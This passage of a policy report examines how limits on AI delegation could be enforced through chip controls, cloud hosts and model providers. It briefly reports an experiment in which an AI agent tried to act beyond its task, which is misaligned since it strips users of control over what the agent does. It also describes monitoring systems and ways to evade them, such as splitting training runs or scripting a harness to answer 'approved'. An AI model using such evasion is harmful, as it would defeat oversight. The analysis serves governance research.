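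### Finding and disabling chips after the sale

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. At the time of Huang's testimony, the bill had support from both parties but had not become law.

The most practical way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Suppose a server in Singapore receives the answer within five milliseconds. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in that time, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres to allow for the round trip. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also delay a signal. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up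 and maintain over several years.

Other proposals would build controls into the chip. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips that stop after a set number of operations or need a renewable licence, so that governments could prevent anyone from training a model above an agreed size. They acknowledge that the hardware is not ready.

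In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty such mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table shows how the main controls on chips were rated and where they stood in American law in early December 2026.

| Control | How it works | Ansari's rating | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The seller needs permission to ship a chip to certain buyers or countries | Currently deployable | In force |
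| Location check by signal delay | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Near-term | In a bill, the Chip Security Act |
| Chip registry | Authorities track each numbered chip from factory to disposal | Near-term | Proposal only |
| On-chip meter | The chip counts its operations and can stop at a limit | Requires research and development | Design only |
| Off-switch | The chip stops working unless an authority renews its licence | Requires research and development | Design only |
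| Built-in networking limit | The chip exchanges data too slowly with others to form a large cluster | Speculative | Design only |

The mechanisms that control a chip most closely are the furthest from use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the mechanisms would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make such controls harder to impose. Chips sold in the meantime would lack them.

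Off-switches also face a political objection, because a government that could disable chips abroad would have power over every country that relied on them. One possible solution is to require several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the details of such an arrangement.

### Why chipmakers cannot see how people use AI

A chipmaker's sales records show who bought a chip and where it first went, but not what the chip does. After the sale, the chip runs in someone else's building on software that its owner chooses, and the owner has no general duty to tell the maker about it. Egan and Heim write that an exporter can neither take a chip back nor control its end use.

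Better hardware would only partly change this. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track its operations, memory use and power consumption, and Ansari discusses adapting them for regulation. But a counter measures how much arithmetic a chip performs, and that amount could be the same whether a bank uses a model to draft advice for a loan officer or lets it reject applicants on its own.

A more ambitious technique, called a trusted execution environment, isolates a program inside the chip and produces a cryptographic certificate of what ran there. This could eventually prove that a company ran an approved version of some software, but not that the person who clicked "approve" had read what they were approving. The technique is also hard to apply to large systems because, according to Ansari, current versions on AI chips do not support work spread across many chips.

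### The four roles of a cloud host

A cloud host keeps the chips in its own data centres and rents them out, so it has a continuing relationship with the customer. It can see how much computing power the customer uses and cut off access at any time. Heim and colleagues based their four roles for cloud hosts on these advantages.

The first role is securer. Hosts already use guards, locks, firewalls and access controls. Heim and colleagues think these protect a careful customer against most opportunistic attackers, but not against hackers working for a well-resourced state. Security matters to any limit on AI use because someone who steals a model's weights could publish them, and the model provider would then lose control over how people use the model.

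As a record keeper, the host keeps information about its customers and how they use computing power. Heim and colleagues distinguish this from reporting. In many cases the host would release the records only when the law required it, for example after an AI system had caused serious harm and investigators wanted to know who had been running it.

A verifier checks customers' claims. It might confirm a company's identity or test a claim that it was training several small models rather than one large one. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

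In its last role, as enforcer, a host can refuse a customer, slow the customer's work or close the account. Hosts already suspend accounts that break their terms of service. Blocking only one model on an account is much harder, because the host would have to look at the customer's code or data to find it.

How well a host can perform these roles depends on what it knows. The next table summarises what Heim and colleagues found from interviews with six cloud hosts and from published privacy policies.

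| Information | Does the host already have it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details and internet address | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power consumption and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some hosts do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
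| The customer's code, data and model settings | No, hosts typically cannot inspect these, by design | The host would first need access to them |

Hosts can therefore use existing records to learn who rents their chips, how many, and roughly for what kind of work. Enforcing a limit on AI delegation would require information from the last row, such as the instructions a company gives its AI agent and whether the agent can act without approval.

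### Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud hosts to identify their largest AI customers, much as banks identify account holders. The requirement would apply to customers whose use exceeded a threshold of total computing operations, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. Hosts would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could also order hosts to deny access to specific customers.

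Hosts could estimate whether a customer had reached a computing threshold from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, which they already record for billing. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Ten thousand of them would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A host that did not know how fast the chips had run could assume full speed to get an upper limit on the number of operations.

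In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable AI models. The proposal drew on a 2021 presidential order about foreign hackers who used American cloud services and on Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

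The proposal appears to have gone no further. In April 2026 Ansari still rated identity checks for computing power "near-term" and cited the revoked order as the American precedent. The November 2026 export rule revives part of the idea, because data centres abroad must now investigate certain customers or risk losing access to American chips.

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule concern foreign customers, but a limit on delegation would mostly apply to people and companies in the United States. Heim and colleagues recommended extending identity checks to American customers, but only those who use enough computing power to build the most advanced models.

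### Why training stands out and everyday use does not

A very large training run is easy to notice. Heim and colleagues expected such a run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips and keep them working at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in characteristic patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. A host could begin by looking only at customers who rent enough chips for such a run, which would let it ignore the vast majority of jobs.

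Software can help classify the remaining jobs. In one set of experiments, programs trained on technical data from more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished between types of AI work with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues treat this result cautiously because the researchers mostly created the jobs themselves, on a small range of equipment. A 5 per cent error rate might also be too high in practice. A host that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 innocent jobs would have 500 false alarms to investigate.

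Customers may also try to hide a training run by disguising its pattern of activity or dividing it among several hosts, so that each sees only part of it. Ansari found no systematic tests of how well classification works against deliberate evasion. New methods let developers train a single model on chips in different places. Start-ups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by the standards of the leading companies, but the methods weaken the assumption that all serious training happens in a few large clusters.

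Everyday use is much harder to pick out. Suppose a shopkeeper's AI agent processes a million tokens, or fragments of words, each day, and the model performs 200 billion operations per token. In a year the agent would use about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU's training threshold. The cloud host would probably rent its chips to a model provider or software company rather than to the shopkeeper, and that company would use them to handle requests from thousands or millions of people. The host could probably tell that the company was running a model on a large scale, but the shopkeeper would not appear in the host's records.

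In *Beyond Training*, Ansari considers whether more detailed measurements would help. Providers could measure the energy that each request consumes, but none of the major providers in the study offered this, and the paper rates it speculative. Some models activate only some of their internal components, called "experts", for each request, and logs of the active experts could help distinguish writing code from recalling facts. Providers would need to adapt their systems to supply these logs to regulators, which Ansari thinks they could do within two or three years. But a log that identified a request as legal reasoning would not show whether a lawyer made the final decision.

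As models use more computing power at inference, the amount used in training also becomes a less reliable guide to what they can do. In Ansari's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁶ by using more computation on each question. A regulator that watched only training runs could miss the first model.

### Privacy and legal objections

Companies put trade secrets and personal data on rented computers because they trust the host not to look. Requiring hosts to monitor customers could damage that trust. Heim and colleagues reply that hosts can estimate the type and size of a job without reading the customer's files, using data they mostly already have. They also propose examining only the few companies that can build or run the most advanced models. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and place fewer restrictions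 on information about companies.

These replies are persuasive for the scheme Heim and colleagues had in mind. They are much weaker for a limit on delegation, which would apply to many small businesses and individuals and require hosts to learn what people do with AI. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that some technical measurements of how a chip is working could reveal details of the customer's data.

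Confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments, might eventually let customers prove they followed a rule without showing the host their work. But it would suit rules about software better than rules about people.

Another objection is that governments could misuse the information. Officials would have less routine access if hosts kept the records and released them only after a legal demand, instead of reporting automatically. Regulators who only want to follow national trends could receive anonymous totals. These safeguards depend on the law that creates the scheme, and a later government could weaken them.

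If a customer divides its work among five cloud hosts, each may see too little to recognise a violation. The hosts could combine their records, but this would spread customers' information more widely and might break competition law. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what American hosts may share under antitrust rules.

National borders complicate enforcement. An American host may run a data centre in one country for a customer in another, under conflicting privacy laws. Foreign governments may distrust a host that reports to the US government, and customers may move to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues therefore think their scheme's success depends on several countries adopting it.

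### What this means for limits on delegation

Chipmakers and cloud hosts are best placed to enforce rules about how much computing power is used and where. A government could limit how much a company may rent without a licence, and the host could check this from its bills. The government could also require certain public services to run their AI systems inside the country, and the host could check this because it knows where its data centres are. Either rule might slow the spread of AI in general, but a cap on computing power would apply equally to a company that uses AI to advise its staff and one that uses it to replace them.

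Hosts could also help after someone else discovers a violation. Suppose inspectors found that a recruitment firm was letting software reject applicants without the human review required by law. They could order the cloud host to suspend the firm's account. This would work quickly if the firm ran its own model on rented chips, but it might also shut down the firm's payroll and website. If the firm bought its AI from a software company, suspending that company's account would cut off all its other customers too. Inspectors would then do better to approach the software company or the model provider, which can restrict one customer or change how the product works.

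## What model providers can be required to do

A model provider has much more direct contact with users than a cloud host does. When it runs a model on its own servers, every prompt and answer passes through its systems, and it often also supplies the software that lets the model take actions. The law could therefore impose product, access and reporting duties on the provider. These duties differ in how much the provider must learn about its users.

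A product duty applies to the provider's own system, and the provider can meet it without knowing who any user is. An access duty requires the provider to know who its customers are. A reporting duty also requires the provider's staff or software to examine the content of customers' work.

| Duty | Example for a limit on AI delegation | What the provider must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An agent waits for confirmation before a consequential action, stops after a set time unattended, or has no permission to make payments | Nothing about any individual |
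| Access | Only verified customers may use agents that work for hours without approval | Who the customer is |
| Reporting | The provider flags customers whose agents make more unsupervised decisions than the law allows | Who the customer is and what they do with AI |

The type of requirement largely determines whether enforcement through providers replaces state surveillance or only shifts it to companies. A confirmation step works the same way whether or not the provider knows who the user is. But to report excessive delegation, a provider would have to collect much the same information that the state would need to monitor users itself.

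### Limits built into the product

An AI agent consists of a model and surrounding software called a harness. The harness connects the model to tools such as email, files and payment systems, and determines when a human must step in. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. The agent may pause for approval before each consequential action, act first and show the result for review, or run freely until something triggers a halt, such as an irreversible operation. Operators can adjust these settings for each task, tool and organisation, so a law could fix some of them without changing the model.

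Confirmation steps are the most obvious way to limit delegation. A personnel agent might prepare a dismissal but wait for a manager to approve it. But people often approve things they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent sometimes tried to do more than its task required. Participants with a human-approval setting approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions the agent asked them about, or 40 per cent. Others wrote permission rules in advance, and the agent asked them only about actions their rules left open. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about, or 67 per cent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the rules affected which actions people saw.

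The usefulness of approval also depends on what the person sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details. Asking for approval more often helps only partly, because agents now carry out too many actions in a row for anyone to approve each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. A legislature could specify which delegated decisions need a human at such a point, such as dismissals and refusals of credit.

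Users may also switch approval off if the product lets them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned on fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used the product about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. A product duty would have to make providers remove or restrict this option, which would annoy many experienced users.

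Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. This suggests they were watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that need less approval, but its argument is reasonable for programming, where people can test the results. The argument is weaker for a limit on delegation, which is meant to keep people making decisions, because someone who steps in occasionally still leaves most decisions to the agent.

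A cap on unattended running time would be easier to enforce, because the provider only has to time the agent. But it would mostly stop long programming jobs rather than consequential decisions. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, so a 45-minute cap would have affected roughly one turn in a thousand in January. An agent can reject a loan application in seconds, so a bank could have it reject thousands a day without reaching the cap.

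Restricted permissions limit what an agent can do instead of how long it can run. An agent with no payment tool cannot pay anyone, unless it can reach a bank's website some other way. This exception matters because some tools have many uses, as Stein (2026) explains in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, or require approval for it, because its purpose is obvious. But a tool that controls a web browser can look up the weather or empty a bank account. Such general-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 per cent of the downloads that Stein tracked.

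Who sets the permissions also matters. Among the first 94 participants in the overreach experiment, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they arose. This is a reason to have providers set the restrictions, though the experiment did not test how well providers would set them.

### Identity checks

An access duty might let anyone use a chatbot but require a verified account for highly autonomous agents. Providers already check users' identities for some models, mainly to prevent cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

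The checks vary in strictness. heise online's *AI access only with verification* describes one of the simpler ones, in which OpenAI required organisations that wanted to use its upcoming models through its programming interface to have a representative present an official identity document. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks some users for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, which Anthropic can consult when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

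OpenAI requires more from people who want its models' full abilities in computer security. Individuals in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme must pass government ID and know-your-customer checks and log in with a hardware security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations must describe their professional use. In return, the models refuse fewer requests. For example, they will help analyse malicious software, but not deploy it. OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

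Some models are available only to selected customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three versions of its Mythos model that only approved partners can use. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026).

Providers can evidently verify selected groups of users, but verifying everyone who uses an agent would be a much larger task. Identity would also be less useful for limiting delegation than it is for security. Knowing who is asking helps with security because the same request may be proper from a company's security team and dangerous from a criminal. But a shopkeeper who proves their identity can delegate just as much as before.

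Identity checks would still make some rules enforceable. Suppose the law allowed each person ten hours of unattended agent time a week. A provider that knew its customers could stop one person from opening five accounts. But that person could get thirty hours by using three providers, unless the providers shared their records or a central register counted everyone's use. An access duty that worked well would then begin to resemble monitoring. An exemption for small users could also lead to identity checks, because the provider would have to know which users were small.

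### What reporting requires

A provider that must report customers for delegating too much has to examine a series of requests. One automated stock order means little, but 500 in a row without a human reply may indicate too much delegation. Providers face the same problem with cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Each request might look harmless by itself.

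Many businesses had arranged for providers to delete their data immediately, which makes such patterns hard to find. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The company expected this to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not do the same.

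OpenAI soon offered customers an alternative, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The data stays on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Software looks for suspicious patterns and reports to OpenAI only the type and severity of the problem. Anthropic has since developed a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The system's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses.

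With such a system, a provider could report a violation without any employee reading a customer's prompts. The software might send the regulator only a notice that a certain company's agents had exceeded the limit. This would improve privacy, but the software would still have to read everything, and a later government could add to the list of things it looked for. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a search for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen login details. Adding ordinary business decisions to that search would greatly expand it.

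Anthropic's system also sends its alerts directly to the customer. This makes sense when a thief has stolen the customer's password or an agent has gone out of control, because the customer wants to stop the activity. But a bank that has deliberately automated its loan decisions would learn nothing from the alert and have no reason to act on it. Enforcing a delegation limit would therefore require sending the alert to someone else.

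A legal duty to report can override a promise of privacy. For example, the law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention. Reviewers presumably need to see an image before accusing anyone. They would often need to see the content in a delegation case too, because the facts would be harder to judge.

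Individuals have less protection than companies. OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its consumer plans, free or paid, and Anthropic already kept consumers' prompts and answers for safety purposes before June 2026. A reporting duty could therefore expose a shopkeeper with a personal account more easily than a large bank. Some providers already refer certain users to the police.

### Can a provider tell delegation from advice?

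A provider that examined everything its customers sent would still have to work out which requests counted as delegation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists five roles for AI. A tool automates small parts of a task, and a consultant does more but only when a person asks. A collaborator shares the work equally with a person, an expert leads it with human guidance, and an agent works with full autonomy. A limit on delegation would presumably allow the first two roles and restrict the last two. But the same model can fill all five, and its role depends partly on what people do with its answers. Four invented cases illustrate the problem.

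| Case | What happens | What the provider's log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Someone asks a chatbot about every purchase, email and career choice, and copies each recommendation by hand | Questions and answers in ordinary language |
| A bank | An agent assesses loan applications and approves them | Applicants' details, assessments, calls to a tool that records decisions, and perhaps a message that a loan officer agreed |
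| A small shop | An agent checks the stock and orders more from suppliers | Stock levels, prices and calls to an ordering tool |
| A ministry | Officials have a model draft rulings on benefit claims and sign them unread | Case files, instructions and draft rulings |

In the first case, the log would look like a record of advice. The person has stopped exercising their own judgement, but they act on the model's answers in a shop or an email program, where the provider cannot see them do it. The number of questions is weak evidence of this, because someone else might ask just as many and reject half the answers. Users sometimes mention that they followed a suggestion, but a rule that relied on such remarks would miss everyone who doesn't make them.

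The ministry's log would also look like a record of advice, because it would contain the same files and drafts whether or not officials carefully rewrote every ruling. Speed might offer a clue, since an official who requests 200 drafts in an hour is not reading each one as it arrives, though they might read them all the next day. A confirmation step would not help, because officials already confirm each ruling by signing it.

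The bank's log could overstate or understate how much human review takes place. A message that a loan officer agreed might come from someone who clicked without reading, or from a program that sends the message automatically. If there is no such message, an officer may still review the decision later in the bank's own system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that when approvals are a formality, an agent is more autonomous than its settings indicate. It recommends checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice harmless errors that testers have planted. A provider could collect some of this evidence if it supplied the approval screen. Otherwise the evidence would be in the bank's records, and a banking inspector could ask for it.

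Delegation would be most visible in the shop's log, because the agent places the orders itself. But the owner may have made the real decision by telling the agent to buy 20 bags of flour whenever fewer than ten remain, a rule that ordinary stock-control software can follow without AI. If the owner instead told the agent to keep the shop profitable, the agent would make many more decisions, but its calls to the ordering tool might look the same. To tell these cases apart, the provider would have to read the owner's instructions and judge how much freedom they left the agent.

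A provider can therefore tell fairly well whether an AI system carried out an action through a tool, but it often cannot tell who made the decision. A state that relied on providers' logs to enforce a limit would mostly catch users like the shopkeeper, whose agent acts openly and does little harm, and would miss the ministry, where the delegation matters far more. But a ministry is one of the easier organisations to inspect. Auditors could compare signed rulings with the drafts and ask officials to explain their reasons.

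### What researchers have measured

The same difficulty affects measurements of real agents. For its 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, for example to run code or send an email. Anthropic's model, Claude, read the context of each call and estimated how risky the call was and whether a human was involved.

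About 73 per cent of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and about 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. A human was involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones.

Anthropic checked some of these classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the company treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because Anthropic could not see any later human review in customers' own systems. It also could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered really happened. About half the calls came from software engineering. The 73 per cent figure therefore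 describes what one provider's logs appear to show, and is a poor guide to how many decisions people actually make.

Working outside any provider, Stein studied agents through 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that reason about it and those that act, such as by editing a file or sending money. Human experts who checked samples agreed with the model's classifications 81 per cent of the time. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the period. The number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

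This method requires no access to anyone's prompts, and AISI has tried it with the UK's financial authorities as an early warning of changes in how agents make payments. But the figures have serious limits. A downloaded package may never be used, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages to download data. The study also measured what agents can do, while their autonomy depends on how someone configures them. The shop's ordering tool would count the same whether or not the owner approved each order.

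A provider can also analyse its users in aggregate. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, uses Claude to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that researchers can study the groups without reading anyone's conversation. In the autonomy study, Anthropic left out groups with too few tool calls or customers. Another privacy-preserving analysis by the company covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

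A government could require every large provider to publish regular reports of this kind. They might show that delegation was growing quickly in hiring or lending, and help lawmakers decide whether a limit was worth having. They would not identify violators, which is why they protect privacy, and they could miss important cases. If only one ministry used a model to write its rulings, the minimum group size would probably remove it from the results.

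### Companies between the provider and the user

Often the provider does not deal with the user directly. A recruitment software company, for example, might build its product on a provider's model and sell it to 2,000 employers. The provider knows the software company but not the employers, and receives only requests from the company's servers. Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests sent through its programming interface belong to the same agent's session, though it can in Claude Code. Without that information, a provider would struggle to enforce even a simple cap on how long an agent runs.

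Confirmation steps are also easier to defeat when a software company writes its own harness, because the provider can train the model to ask questions but cannot make sure that a person answers them. In Claude Code, Anthropic controls both the model and the harness. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when unsure, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the recruitment company could program its own harness to answer every such question with "approved".

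Cloud companies that resell models can hide even the prompts from the companies that made them. InfoQ (2026) reports that, until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, prompts and answers on Amazon's Bedrock, which offers businesses models from several providers, stayed inside Amazon's systems and the model providers never saw them. Fable 5 came with the 30-day retention rule, which applies on every platform. AWS's *Data retention* still describes a mode, available for some models, in which Amazon neither stores a customer's requests nor shares them with the model provider.

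Unlike a host that only rents out chips, a reseller of this kind runs the model and handles the prompts itself. For customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards through Bedrock, Amazon operates the monitoring and all the data stays within its environment. A reporting duty on Anthropic alone might therefore miss these customers, and the law would have to cover Amazon as well.

Providers could refuse to sell through channels where they cannot monitor use. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive cybersecurity models for this reason, both on other companies' platforms and for customers with zero data retention. Providers that did this with all their models would lose some customers. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes more companies turning to open models because they want guaranteed control of their data.

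Regulators could also divide duties among the parties involved. The EU's AI Act has separate obligations for companies that provide models, companies that build systems with them and organisations that use those systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the gaps between what each of these parties knows, and that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately solve the resulting "many hands" problem, in which no single party is clearly responsible.

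Contracts could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic already lets certain products built on Claude offer their business customers zero data retention, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Similar terms could require the recruitment company to include a real approval step and keep evidence that people use it. The provider would then have to police its business customers, as Apple polices app developers. With thousands of such customers, enforcement would no longer involve just a few firms.

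For some actions, a company at the other end of the chain is better placed to check. For example, an agent that pays a supplier needs a bank or a payment company. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions such as large financial transfers and legal registrations. A bank might ask for the customer's fingerprint before every payment above £10,000, whichever model prepared it and however many companies were involved. This would also work when the agent used a web browser instead of a payment tool. It would not cover the ministry's rulings, which need only an official's signature.

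## Exempting small users and small firms

A bank that asks for a fingerprint only on payments above £10,000 applies a de minimis exemption, which lets smaller payments go through without one. Most proposals for regulating AI through providers include a similar exemption, but they differ in what they exempt.

An exemption can cover small users, small providers or small models, which are easy to confuse but don't always go together. For example, a shopkeeper can use the most powerful model on the market through a website, and a large bank can run a small model that rejects thousands of applicants a day.

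| Exemption | Example | What it mainly protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small users | A shop with fewer than ten staff may delegate as much as it likes | Privacy, because nobody has to inspect the shop | The combined effect of many small users |
| Small providers | A start-up with little revenue need not pay for audits | Competition with large providers | Small companies with dangerous models, and customers who switch to them to avoid the rule |
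| Small models | A university need not report the modest models it trains | Research | Small models that make important decisions |

HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have exempted AI users that the federal government classes as small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the bill as the most prominent American attempt to regulate how people use AI. It would have required other companies to write impact assessments when AI decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, banking, insurance or other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment merely because a social network's algorithm chose who saw its job advertisement, and a small firm could hardly have kept up with such paperwork.

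The argument for exempting small providers is that compliance often costs a small company about as much as a large one. A $1 million audit is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a provider that takes in $500 million, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $5 million. Without an exemption, the law could drive out small providers and leave the market to the largest firms.

Small models are exempt mainly because many people train them, usually for harmless purposes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that a high compute threshold keeps the burden on industry low, because only five to ten companies in the world would have to comply, and each does a training run that large once or twice a year.

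### The thresholds in law

Several recent laws cover "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. They exempt small models, and most also treat small providers more leniently. They place their duties on developers, so a user's size makes no difference.

The main American example is *California SB 53* (2025), which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer must also publish and follow a safety framework if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The revenue threshold was originally $100 million, but legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

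New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training cost of $100 million and also covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Illinois has adopted the same definition in SB 315.

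The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but a developer can avoid the strictest duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Regulators can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by a Washington think tank, says that basic documentation and copyright duties begin at 10²³ operations. Companies that retrain someone else's frontier model for a special purpose face only light transparency duties.

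Congress has considered several versions of a federal rule. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The state laws, by contrast, use revenue only to decide which developers have the heavier duties (FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them). The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026 text) combines revenue with spending on AI development, both measured over three years.

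| Law or proposal | Model threshold (operations) | Company threshold | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | As in California | The legislatures |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, open to rebuttal | None | The European Commission |
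| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue, for any duties | Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A Commerce Department official, who may only raise them |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The same official, who may only raise them |

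Whether a threshold is based on revenue or spending matters most for young companies. A company that has raised $3 billion from investors and spent it on a very powerful model might have only $30 million a year in revenue. It would not face California's heavier duties, but it would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act once its revenue over three years passed $50 million. If it had no revenue, it would fall below both thresholds.

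Even a modest change to the model threshold can be controversial. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

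### What the thresholds mean in chips

An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model, or roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ in three months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 32,000 chips for three months, and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 3,200. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the larger run costs around $140 million and the smaller one $14 million.

A compute threshold works very well for exempting small users and hobbyists, who will not cross it by accident. A single H100 would need about 800 years to reach the European threshold and 8,000 to reach the American one.

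The European threshold exempts ordinary use entirely, because the law counts only the operations that go into training a single model. A million shopkeepers with agents like the one in the earlier example would together use about 7 × 10²⁵ operations a year, or seven times the threshold, but none of those operations would count toward it.

### Why compute thresholds age

The Biden administration chose the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. It also reports that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold would then cover many ordinary models, although it was meant for a few exceptional ones.

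In May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the line in Epoch's list, and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true figures may well be higher, because outsiders often have to guess how much computing power a developer used.

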